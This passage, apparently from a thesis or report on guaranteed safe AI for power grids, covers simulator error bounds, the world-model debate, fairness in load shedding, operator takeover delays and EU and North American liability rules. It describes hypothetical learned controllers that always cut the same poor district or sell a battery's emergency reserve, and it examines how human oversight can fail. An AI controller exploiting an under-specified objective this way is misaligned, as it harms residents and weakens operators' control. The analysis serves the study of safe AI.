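Estimating the distance can require as much real data as testing the controller directly. If a certain kind of fault happens on 1% of real days but never in the simulator, the distance is at least 0.01. An engineer would need 299 independent days without the fault to show with 95% confidence that it happens on no more than 1% of days. Showing that it happens on no more than one day in a million would take about 3 million days, or 8,200 years. The full distance is even harder to estimate, because it covers every possible event, including those the engineer hasn't thought of.

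For this reason, engineers usually have to build the bound from what they know about the components, such as a pump's tested capacity or a relay's setting. Small errors still accumulate. In the earlier example, the one in 10,000 chance of model error each hour could add up to a distance of 58% between the model and the real system over a year.

Total variation distance can also be much too strict. If a simulated tank always ends the day at exactly 5.00 metres and the real one always ends at 5.01, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. A better bound gives the engineer credit for a near match. Pair each real run with a simulated one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that their levels ever differ by more than $r$. Then

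$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{level comes within } r \text{ of a limit, or passes it}) + \varepsilon.$$

If a real run fails and its simulated partner stays within $r$ of it, the simulated run must have failed or come within $r$ of failing. With $r = 0.3$, the engineer would count as a failure every simulated run in which the level drops to 1.3 or rises to 8.7. Small errors then matter much less, but the engineer still needs evidence for $\varepsilon$, and if 1% of predictions were badly wrong, that would again add 1% to the bound.

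The comparison also has to use the new controller. A simulator may match a grid closely while human operators keep the voltage well below its limit, but be inaccurate when a learned controller runs the grid closer to the limit to save money. Even if Malik's Grid2Op shield had never failed in the simulator, a claim about a real grid would still need evidence of this kind.

### The dispute over world models

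Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that these problems undermine much of the approach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Hypothesis tool for testing software with randomly generated inputs, argues that a proof based on a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather people studied the threats directly. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

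Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly argues that guarantees will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

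Ammann accepts that a guarantee describes a model, but replies that a model can be sound without being exact. If the model includes everything the real system might do, a proof of safety in the model also applies to the real system, even if the model's predictions are vague.

Whether engineers can build such a model depends on which part of a grid they model. The flow through a known set of lines follows well-tested equations, and engineers can measure the lines and add a margin for error. A guarantee about gradual overloads in a small, well-metered network therefore seems achievable. But a sound model of the whole Iberian grid's fast voltage behaviour in April 2025 would have needed the real protection settings of many plants and a reliable limit on unmetered solar generation. The inquiry found many settings that broke the rules and large gaps in the data, so the assumption very probably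 did not hold there.

Dickson also argues that a proof needs detailed data about the starting state. Ammann answers that this is true only of a deterministic model, and that a range is often enough. For a grid, Ammann's argument is more convincing. An operator doesn't have to know the output of every rooftop panel, because the total installed capacity gives an upper limit, as long as someone keeps the register of installations complete.

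A sound model must also be precise enough to prove something useful. If it allows every power station to disconnect at once, no controller can be proved safe. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in a simulator. The designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot won some of its matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound, so it is evidence that a rough model can be good enough for training, but not that it can support a proof. A bad prediction is also more serious on a grid than in table tennis, because it may disconnect a city.

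The main drawback of a sound model for a grid is the spare capacity it requires. The panel found that more reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which suggests that a cautious model need not make control impossible. But nobody has calculated how much capacity a full proof would require, so it is unclear whether a utility could afford it.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof moves the problem to the model, but this can still help, because an engineer can test a relay or measure a pump much more easily than check every response of a large neural network. Several controllers can also share one well-tested model, so engineers don't have to repeat all the testing for each controller. This advantage disappears if the model is itself a large neural network that nobody can inspect. In either case, engineers need to study threats directly, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends, to decide what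 to include in $W$.

Ammann also points out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't make all assumptions equally safe. An independent float switch relies on a few parts that a technician can test in minutes, whereas a proof of grid stability may rely on thousands of settings at plants with different owners. A utility should compare what each method assumes and how easily it can check those assumptions.

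Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provable safety, proposes designing systems from the start so that engineers can verify them. This is a good approach for new grid equipment. The Iberian panel recommends switching reactors automatically and requiring solar plants to stay connected during brief voltage spikes. Both changes would make a grid safer and easier to model. Existing equipment is harder to deal with, since millions of small inverters are already in people's homes and many will stay there for years.

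Ammann expects advanced AI to make accurate models cheaper and faster to build. For a grid, AI would help write the equations and perhaps find contradictions in the records, but it would not supply a fault recording that a plant never made or a relay setting that nobody has disclosed. Collecting and checking that information could easily take longer than writing the model.

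## Whether a controller proven safe is also human-aligned

A controller can be proven safe in an accurate model and still run the plant in a way nobody wants. The proof shows that the plant stays inside the safe set $S$, but people chose $S$ and may have left something out or disagreed about what belongs in it. "Human-aligned" can cover at least four claims about a controller, and each needs its own evidence.

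| Claim | Evidence it needs | How a reservoir controller could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The controller meets its specification | A proof, given the model | The level leaves the range from 1 to 9 metres |
| The specification says what the engineers meant | Review of what the specification permits and forbids | The level stays at 9 all summer and the water goes stale |
| The controller follows the operators' preferences | Records or tests of the operators' choices | The pump starts and stops every other hour, which wears it out |
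| The people affected would accept the trade-offs | Consultation with those people | The pump runs at night to save money and keeps the neighbours awake |

A proof shows only that the controller meets its specification, because it takes the specification as given. If an engineer types a minimum level of 0.1 metres instead of 1, the verifier will prove that the level stays above 0.1 metres.

Less obvious mistakes come from rules that seem sensible. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, gives the example of a controller that, in tests, wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high. Engineers then forbid shutdowns above a certain level of demand, and the new rule blocks an emergency shutdown after an equipment failure. Dalrymple uses the example to criticise ad hoc fixes to tested systems, and proposes that domain experts translate safety requirements into equations instead.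 But the experts could write the same bad rule as an equation, and the proof would then guarantee that the plant keeps running when it should stop.

A verifier can help engineers find such mistakes. For example, they could ask whether the specification ever requires a faulty plant to stay on, and the verifier would return a case where it does. The engineers still have to think of the question and recognise that the answer shows a mistake.

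### Two load-shedding plans with the same proof

When a grid can't supply everyone, operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest running. Suppose a line rated at 92 MW supplies a town of ten districts during a ten-day cold spell. Nine districts draw 10 MW each in the evening. The tenth has older, poorly insulated homes with electric heating, and draws 12 MW. The total is 102 MW, so the controller has to disconnect one district for three hours every evening.

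One plan rotates the power cuts, so each district loses 3 hours of power over the ten days. Another plan always disconnects the tenth district, which loses all 30 hours. The line carries at most 92 MW under the rotation and 90 MW under the fixed plan. If the specification limits only the flow on the line, the same proof covers both plans.

A learned controller could easily settle on the fixed plan. Disconnecting the tenth district leaves 2 MW of spare capacity, so a reward for lightly loaded lines would favour it every evening. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of this kind of outcome, in which an AI diverts energy from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's performance. Conventional software can do something similar. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) notes that algorithms which minimise power losses tend to disconnect remote customers, because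 more energy is lost in delivering power to them.

Safety terms in learned controllers don't necessarily account for who has already lost power. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) trains a controller to shed load in emergencies. Its safety term depends on the voltage at each point in the grid and includes no record of which customers have already been cut off.

The town's engineers could add one. Let $h_i$ be the hours that district $i$ has lost so far, and require

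$$\max_i h_i - \min_i h_i \le 3.$$

The fixed plan breaks this rule on the second evening, when the gap reaches 6 hours. A shield can enforce the rule by permitting cuts only to a district that has lost the fewest hours. Each cut raises that district's total from the minimum to 3 hours above it, and no other district was already higher than that, so the gap never exceeds 3 hours. A proof can therefore cover fairness as well as line flow once someone has written a fairness rule.

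Writing the fairness rule is harder than proving that a controller follows it. Suppose one district contains a hospital and the town exempts it from cuts. The other nine take one cut each, and on the tenth evening one of them has to take a second. That district has then been cut for 6 hours more than the hospital's district, so no controller can satisfy the fairness rule, the exemption and the line limit together, and somebody has to decide which to relax.

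Outages of equal length can also cause unequal harm. Suppose it is −5°C outside and 20°C in every home when the power goes off, and the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures shrinks by a factor of $e$ in 50 hours in a well-insulated home but in 10 hours in a poorly insulated one. After 3 hours, the well-insulated home has cooled to 18.5°C and the poorly insulated one to 13.5°C. If fairness means that everyone's home cools by the same amount, the tenth district should lose power for only 36 minutes at a time.

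Researchers have proposed several ways to make the strength of a fairness rule adjustable. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) adds fairness to a load-shedding problem as a single convex constraint with a setting $\varepsilon$. For $n$ districts, one constraint of this type is

$$\sum_i h_i \ \ge\ \bigl(1 + \varepsilon(\sqrt{n} - 1)\bigr)\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le 1.$$

It permits any plan at $\varepsilon = 0$, including the fixed one, and only equal hours at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.57$, it would let the town put all the cuts on five districts and spare the other five. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these settings.

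Fairness can also raise costs. In *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), a plan that gave every zone the same number of outages cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest plan. Another plan in the paper divides the disconnected power equally among zones, so zones with larger demand have fewer outages. Under that rule, the poorly insulated district would do slightly better than its neighbours.

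Fairness can conflict with safety. Some utilities disconnect lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting wildfires, and *Sharing the Load* (2022) warns that spreading the resulting power cuts fairly may increase the risk of ignition. Its method caps the total risk, then trades the amount of load cut against fairness using a weight $\beta$ that the operator sets.

Computing a fair plan for power cuts fast enough no longer seems to be the main difficulty. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to predict which constraints will limit the solution, and computed fair cuts within milliseconds on a realistic test grid. Before the computation, people must make political choices, including whether to measure fairness across districts or people, whether last winter's outages matter, who is exempt and how much extra cost is acceptable.

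### Learning from people's choices

Engineers can try to infer requirements from people's choices instead of writing them all down. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version with two questions. An evaluator compares two runs of the system and says which was more helpful and which was more harmless. A common model of such answers assumes that each run $\tau$ has a hidden score $R(\tau)$, and that an evaluator prefers run 1 to run 0 with probability

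$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{R(\tau^0) - R(\tau^1)}}.$$

The method then looks for a controller with a high helpfulness score whose harmlessness score is at least $b$ on average. Any guarantee about $b$ concerns scores inferred from the evaluators' answers. Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be the harmlessness score that the learned model gives controller $\pi$, and $G(\pi)$ the score that people would give it. If the two never differ by more than $\eta$, then

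$$\hat G(\pi) \ge b \ \Rightarrow\ G(\pi) \ge b - \eta.$$

The implication is certain, but $\eta$ is an empirical estimate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) warns that inaccuracies in learned reward and cost models can hinder training. As with simulator errors, training tends to favour controllers whose learned scores are too high, so a value of $\eta$ measured on ordinary runs may be too small for the final controller.

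The estimate requires surveying many people. Suppose 30 operators compare the two load-shedding plans and 18 prefer the rotation. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of all operators who prefer it runs from 41% to 77%, so the survey can't show which plan most operators prefer. A survey of 3,000 operators would settle that, but it wouldn't measure residents' preferences.

Asking the residents creates a different problem. If each district has the same population and everyone votes to keep their own lights on, 90% will prefer the fixed plan. The formula then scores that plan $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the rotation. The model uses the share of people who prefer a plan to measure how much better it is, so it doesn't weigh the slight convenience to nine districts against ten freezing evenings in the tenth.

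Preference learning works better for a narrow question with a consistent answer. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) learns a safety constraint from human corrections, for a type of controller that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. Each correction rules out some possible constraints, and the paper proves a limit on how many corrections the method needs. Suppose a reservoir's operators want the summer water level kept below a fixed height that they have never written down, somewhere between 5 and 9 metres. If each correction halves the remaining range, six corrections narrow it to less than 7 centimetres.

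The proof assumes that the operators' preference has the form the method is designed to learn. If they want a lower level in hot weather, their corrections may conflict so that no fixed height fits them all. The method can detect this and report that the assumed form is wrong. If the corrections don't conflict, it may settle on a height that suits only the weather during training.

Engineers could also let people choose between options instead of learning their preferences. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) produces a set of policies with different trade-offs for grid operators to choose from. The researchers tested the method on a grid with only five nodes, but it keeps the choice visible, which is not the case when a learned reward encodes it in a network's weights.

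### Two papers that combine safety claims with human input

Two papers from 2026 come close to claiming both guaranteed safety and human alignment for power systems. Neither contains a safety proof.

*Enhancing Microgrid Reliability with Human-in-the-Loop Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Hollweg and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a 100 kWh community battery. At each step, the controller charges, discharges or idles the battery, choosing the action with the highest value in a table. Human monitors set the value of unsafe actions to minus infinity, so, according to the paper, the controller can guarantee operation within predefined safety limits.

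The human input consists of two short lists of rules. Removing forbidden actions works like a simple shield if the rules are right and always leave an action to choose, but these rules sometimes leave none. When the microgrid is cut off from the main grid and short of power, they forbid charging and idling. If the battery is also at 10% or below, they forbid discharging too, so no action is permitted. The same happens when the battery is almost full during a surplus. The paper's text also reverses the charge limits in its tables, prohibiting charging at 10% and discharging at 90%.

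A proof that the controller obeys these rules would be of little use in such an emergency. Bui and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and report no human participants, so the paper does not measure alignment either.

Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, make a more modest claim and test it more thoroughly. Their controller sets generator outputs and voltages. A large language model periodically scores its behaviour against operating rules written in ordinary language, including some that are hard to turn into equations. When a score looks unreliable, for instance because violations are severe or the score doesn't match what happened on the simulated grid, an expert reviews it and can correct it or change the scoring instructions. The researchers then train the controller on a weighted sum of this score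 and a conventional reward for low cost and few violations.

Tu and colleagues report these averages over ten simulated test days:

| Test grid | Measure | Conventional reward | With language model | With language model and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | Share of limits broken | 7.41% | 4.26% | 2.53% |
| | Operating cost | 577 | 555 | 613 |
| 118 nodes | Share of limits broken | 9.61% | 9.33% | 8.29% |
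| | Operating cost | 212,000 | 142,000 | 178,000 |

The expert's corrections seem to have helped on the small grid. On the large one, the improvement may be due to chance, because it is about the size of the standard deviation and Tu and colleagues generally used a single random seed. The controller is also far from safe. The standard 118-node grid has around 400 limits of the kind they count, so a violation rate of 8.29% means the controller broke more than 30 of them in an average hour.

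These tests measure cost and physical violations, which are weak evidence of whether the controller follows operators' preferences. Tu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, and they didn't ask operators to compare the resulting decisions. Testing the alignment claim would require a panel of operators who had not helped with the training.

### Operator takeover as an assumption

Many designs depend on an operator to take over and correct whatever the specification missed. A safety argument that relies on takeover is valid only if the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. Suppose the operator notices 95% of problems, understands 90% of those and acts in time on 90% of the ones they understand. Takeover then succeeds 77% of the time. If the controller needs correcting once a year, the plant will have a failure about every four years.

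The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how long the delays can be. The alarm software in an Ohio control room failed shortly after 14:14, but the operators didn't begin to recognise how serious their situation was until about 15:42, by which time three major transmission lines had failed. An uncontrollable cascade began soon after 16:05, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

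At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew at once that something was wrong but misunderstood the problem. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The plant lost cooling water for about 2 hours and 20 minutes before someone shut a second valve.

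The reservoir example can show what such delays do to a guarantee. Suppose the learned controller may fail with the pump stuck off or at full power, and an operator takes over within $t$ hours. Before takeover, the level can fall or rise by at most 1.5 metres an hour, assuming that demand is steady within each hour. The level therefore has to be between

$$1 + 1.5t \quad \text{and} \quad 9 - 1.5t$$

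when the fault begins. If the operator takes 88 minutes, as in Ohio, the controller has to keep the level between 3.2 and 6.8 metres at all times. If the operator takes 2 hours and 20 minutes, the range is 4.5 to 5.5, and the only hourly command that stays inside it is $u = 6 - x$. The learned controller would have no freedom left to save electricity. With any longer delay, no controller could meet the requirement.

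The time available on a grid varies much more. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) puts it at several hours for some problems and a few minutes after an unexpected fault. Its AI assistant suggests remedies in under three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator, who would often have enough time to think. The assistant would have helped little in the Iberian blackout, where operators had less than 80 seconds and had to switch reactors by hand.

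RAND calls for active and capable human oversight, but also describes a grid that already operates second by second, much faster than people can respond. Oversight of such a system must consist mostly of limits people set beforehand and backup controls that act automatically.

Requiring approval avoids some of these problems. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that needs a single-use approval from an operator before it changes the system's state. The operator no longer has to notice that the assistant has acted, but still has to recognise a bad proposal. If 999 out of 1,000 proposals are good, approving one without reading it will usually be harmless, and operators may get into the habit of doing so.

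A utility can measure how well its operators catch wrong suggestions from an AI. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) had two groups run a simulated formaldehyde plant, one with an AI suggestion box and one without. A utility could use a similar set-up, make a few of the suggestions wrong, and record how often and how quickly operators reject them. If operators rejected all of 100 wrong suggestions, the utility could claim with 95% confidence that they miss less than 3% under those conditions. They would probably miss more on a real night shift, when they aren't expecting a test.

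Staff also lose takeover skills they rarely use. The security review *SoK* (2026) argues that infrastructure operators have to design, exercise and maintain human control rather than assume that "nominal override authority" provides it. It recommends drills in which staff run the system with the AI degraded, and limits on AI actions that can't be reversed. These measures make the takeover assumption more credible, but the safety argument should still include a measured response time.

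### Public choice of specifications

Engineers and operators may not be the right people to write a specification alone if it determines who loses power. Ammann adopts the proposal for collective deliberation from the guaranteed safe AI framework as a research aim for ARIA's programme. Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and mathematical bargaining methods would help combine their preferences. The resulting specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Ammann presents this as an open problem, and the thesis doesn't describe a tested procedure.

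The case for deliberation is strongest where people bear different risks. Residents know things that engineers may not, such as which homes depend on electric medical equipment, and people may accept an outage more readily if they had a say in the rule that caused it. Someone who would vote for the fixed plan because it keeps their own lights on might also change their mind after hearing from a family in the tenth district.

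Discussion may also change nothing, and then the result depends on how preferences are combined. If the method is bargaining, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the town already uses the fixed plan, any change makes the other nine districts worse off, so they have no reason to agree. If the town starts from rotation, those nine would have to offer the tenth district something, such as money for insulation, before it accepted more cuts.

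Voting can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose a third of residents rank equal hours first, equal harm second and lowest cost third. Another third rank equal harm first, then lowest cost, then equal hours. The rest rank lowest cost first, then equal hours, then equal harm. Two thirds then prefer equal hours to equal harm, two thirds prefer equal harm to lowest cost, and two thirds prefer lowest cost to equal hours. Each rule loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can determine the winner.

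A practical objection is that the people most likely to lose power have no representative of their own in SAFERai.power, an initiative EPRI (2026) launched to assess the risks of AI in the power sector. Fairness is one of the five attributes the initiative covers. Its more than 25 founding members include utilities, technology companies and reliability organisations, but the list in T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* contains no consumer or residents' group. Residents do have an indirect voice, because some of the utilities are publicly owned and a few have elected boards.

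Another objection is that most of a specification is too technical for a public meeting. Few residents could judge a relay threshold or a barrier function, and a long consultation would delay urgent fixes to the rules. This is a good reason to limit what the public decides. Residents can reasonably discuss how many hours of power any district may lose, who is exempt, and how much more they would pay for a fairer plan. Engineers would then translate the answers into constraints, which they could get wrong as with any other requirement. To check, they could show residents the worst week the specification permits and ask whether they agreed to that.

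Elected councils and utility regulators already make some of these decisions, and they are accountable in ways that a one-off panel isn't. A deliberative panel could advise them, but it shouldn't be able to waive basic protections for a minority, because even after careful discussion, nine districts could vote to leave the tenth without heat.

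## Who answers when a guarantee rests on a simulator

Residents can agree on a good specification and still lose power because one number in the simulator was wrong. Several organisations will have worked on the guarantee, and each may be able to show that it did its part correctly. To find out who is responsible, an investigator has to establish what each organisation vouched for.

### What each party can attest

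Seven parties typically contribute. The verifier in this table is the firm that runs the proof software.

| Party | What it can truthfully attest | What it cannot attest |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | The units it tested performed as the data sheet states, under the test conditions | How an installed unit performs after years of wear or a change of settings |
| Simulator developer | The software solves its equations to a stated accuracy | That the equations and entered values describe a particular plant |
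| Controller developer | How it trained the controller, and which version it delivered | That the plant resembles the simulator |
| Verifier | This controller meets this specification in this model | That the model and specification are right |
| Utility | What equipment it has, how it maintains it and what has happened in operation | How the controller works inside, or settings that the maker keeps secret |
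| Certifier | The evidence met a named standard on the day of the audit | That nothing has changed since |
| Regulator | The utility submitted what the law requires, and staff found no reason to object | That the plant is safe |

None of the parties involved can attest that the simulator fully matches the plant. The utility comes closest, because it can test its own equipment. In a small project, one vendor may fit the simulator, train the controller and run the proof, which leaves fewer people to catch its mistakes.

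### An outage with a valid proof

Suppose a town receives all its power over one line and draws up to 6 MW on winter evenings. If the line fails, a battery supplies the town until a standby generator takes over. The generator's data sheet gives a start time of 10 minutes. The utility installs a learned controller that trades the battery's energy on the electricity market, as long as it holds back enough for an emergency:

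$$6\ \text{MW} \times \tfrac{10}{60}\ \text{h} = 1\ \text{MWh}.$$

The verifier correctly proves that the charge never falls below 1 MWh while the line is in service, so the town keeps its power if the line fails.

Two years earlier, however, the maker had changed the generator's software to warm the engine for longer. The generator now takes 15 minutes to start, but the data sheet still lists 10. In January, ice brings down the line when demand is 6 MW and the battery holds 1.05 MWh. The battery is empty after 10.5 minutes, 4.5 minutes before the generator is ready. The blackout lasts much longer than 4.5 minutes, because every heater in town would come on at once if power returned everywhere, so operators have to reconnect the districts one by one.

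The maker supplied the wrong figure, but the others may share the blame. The simulator developer copied the data sheet without asking whether it was current. The utility started the generator every month but recorded only whether it ran, not how long it took. The error in the data sheet had been harmless while the previous, rule-based controller kept 2 MWh in the battery, enough for 20 minutes, but the new controller learned during training to sell that reserve.

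The verifier could also have warned the utility how little margin the proof left. With a reserve of $E$ megawatt-hours and demand of $L$ megawatts, the guarantee holds only if the generator starts within $60E/L$ minutes, which here is exactly 10. A manager who read that the town would lose power if the start took 11 minutes might well have timed the generator's start. Each extra minute of protection would have required another 0.1 MWh of reserve.

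Suppose instead that the data sheet had correctly listed 10 minutes at 20°C and 15 at −10°C, but the simulator developer had entered only the first figure. The outage would be the same, but the developer would be mainly at fault. Investigators cannot distinguish these cases from the proof or the power failure, so they need a record of where each number came from.

### Whether an optimiser is a safety component in EU law

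The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Few of those duties apply to a learned controller outside the high-risk category, so vendors have good reason to care about the definition.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed that definition in July 2026. A safety component is now one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

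A vendor therefore can't settle the matter by calling its product an optimiser, because the purpose the vendor gives it doesn't determine what happens when it fails. A dosing controller at a waterworks could endanger health if its failure sent cloudy water to homes, because the particles can shield microbes from disinfectant. If an independent meter reliably closed the outlet first, the vendor would have a much better argument for exclusion. A data-centre cooling agent is usually easier to exclude, because the processors slow down when they get hot. The town's battery controller probably counts, because people would rely on the battery's reserve for heat in January.

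The exception mentions health and safety but not property, so it is unclear how the law treats an optimiser whose failure would only wreck transformers. There is also some uncertainty about controllers that the infrastructure needs in order to function, because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act describes infrastructure safety components as systems that are not necessary for that purpose. A vendor could argue that its controller is necessary and is therefore not a safety component. That argument looks weak against the new exception, because a recital cannot override the articles of a law.

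The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, helps only partly. It counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not one that optimises a grid by forecasting demand, because other equipment handles the grid's core safety functions. Software that detects anomalies in grid data counts if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but not if an operator merely checks its findings. None of the examples for electricity, water, gas or heating is a controller that sends commands to the plant.

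The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which date from May, before the definition changed. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the guidelines as a "narrow gateway", since a system must meet several conditions at once to be high-risk. Until a court decides a case about a controller, a cautious vendor would assume that a controller is high-risk if it directly controls drinking water or heat.

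### Duties from December 2027

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension.

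From then on, the provider, normally the controller's developer, has to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The utility has to follow the instructions, assign competent staff and monitor the system. If the controller causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it. A blackout that ends the same night might not qualify unless it also seriously harms someone. These duties don't require a mathematical proof, though one could serve as evidence of robustness.

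For the most part, the provider checks its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that infrastructure systems are assessed without a notified body, the EU's term for an authorised independent assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to review its own quality system and technical documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. Authorities can investigate later, but the law doesn't require an independent certifier to examine the town's proof before the controller goes live.

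Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the arrival of the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management. Good quality management might lead someone to check how old a generator's data sheet is, but it doesn't establish how fast the generator starts.

The July regulation also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or components for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule probably covers companies that sell training simulators, but it doesn't cover developers who publish free, open-source ones such as Grid2Op. In the town's outage, the generator maker was the one supplier whose number was wrong, but the rule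 probably doesn't cover that company either, because it sold an engine to the utility and supplied nothing directly to the controller's developer.

If a vendor installs a controller before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that one installed unit extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore install one controller in November 2027 and keep selling that design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which should cover many municipal waterworks.

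The Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI, but it exempts safety components in critical infrastructure. A utility therefore has no duty under that provision to study whether its load-shedding controller always cuts off the same district.

South Korea, where K-water runs automated treatment works, has had its AI Basic Act in force since January 2026. The act lists drinking water production and energy supply among the uses that can make an AI system "high-impact" and subject to extra duties.

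### Who compensates the residents

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give an injured resident compensation. The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, does that for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show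 that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A resident of the town that lost power could use these rules against the controller's developer, the generator's maker or both. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that defence would fail here because the problem could have been found with a stopwatch. The simulator developer may be harder to hold liable, because the directive covers components integrated into a product or connected to it, and a training simulator usually stays at the developer's office. A claim based on the data sheet would be harder still, because information alone is not a product, although a court could consider misleading instructions when deciding whether the generator was defective.

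The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A family could claim for injuries from the cold, but a bakery could not claim for a day of lost sales. The utility's liability depends mostly on national law and its contracts. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

American customers are often in a weaker position. Julius Strauss, a tenant, fell on the dark basement stairs of his building during the 1977 New York blackout and sued Consolidated Edison. New York's highest court rejected his claim in 1985 because his landlord had the contract for lighting those stairs and the court wanted to limit how many people could sue over one blackout. Other claimants won against the company, but they had to prove gross negligence. A utility that ignored a written warning about its generator would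 be more exposed to such a claim than one that had never received the warning.

### How North American rules treat grid models

The model-testing rules that followed the 1996 western blackout are now part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards. In the United States, federal regulators can enforce them with penalties of more than $1 million a day.

The MOD-033 standard requires grid planners to check their models against actual grid behaviour at least every two years. They must compare a steady-state model with measurements, and simulate a real local disturbance to see whether the simulated response matches the recorded one. But each planner writes its own guidelines for what counts as an unacceptable difference, and a mismatch that is harmless for planning a new line could be large enough to invalidate a tight safety proof.

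Companion standards require owners of larger generators to check their models of voltage and speed controls against a test or a recorded disturbance, generally every ten years. An owner that changes the controls in a way that alters their response has 180 days to supply new data or a plan for obtaining it. Planners can often tolerate that delay, but a controller that relies on the old data could run for half a year under a guarantee that no longer applies. The town's generator would probably be too small for these rules, which also don't cover start times.

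The rules were also slow to catch up with inverters. In 2023, seven years after the California fire that disconnected a large amount of solar power, federal regulators issued Order No. 901, which required NERC to write standards for data, models and performance at solar, wind and battery plants, in stages up to November 2026.

### Functional safety standards and official guidance

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, has useful rules for software tools, though its second edition (2010) doesn't address simulators that train controllers. It sets stricter requirements for tools whose output ends up in the program, such as compilers, than for tools that may fail to reveal a fault, such as test software. By analogy, a simulator that only tests a finished controller should be treated like test software, but one that trains the controller should be treated like a compiler, since its errors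 can become part of the controller's behaviour. Many projects use the same simulator for both, so they should apply the stricter requirements.

IEC 61508 also requires assessors to be more independent as the potential harm grows. At SIL 4, the strictest level, they must belong to a separate organisation. Under the AI Act's internal procedure, by contrast, the provider assesses itself. The standard contains little about AI beyond a recommendation against using it for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

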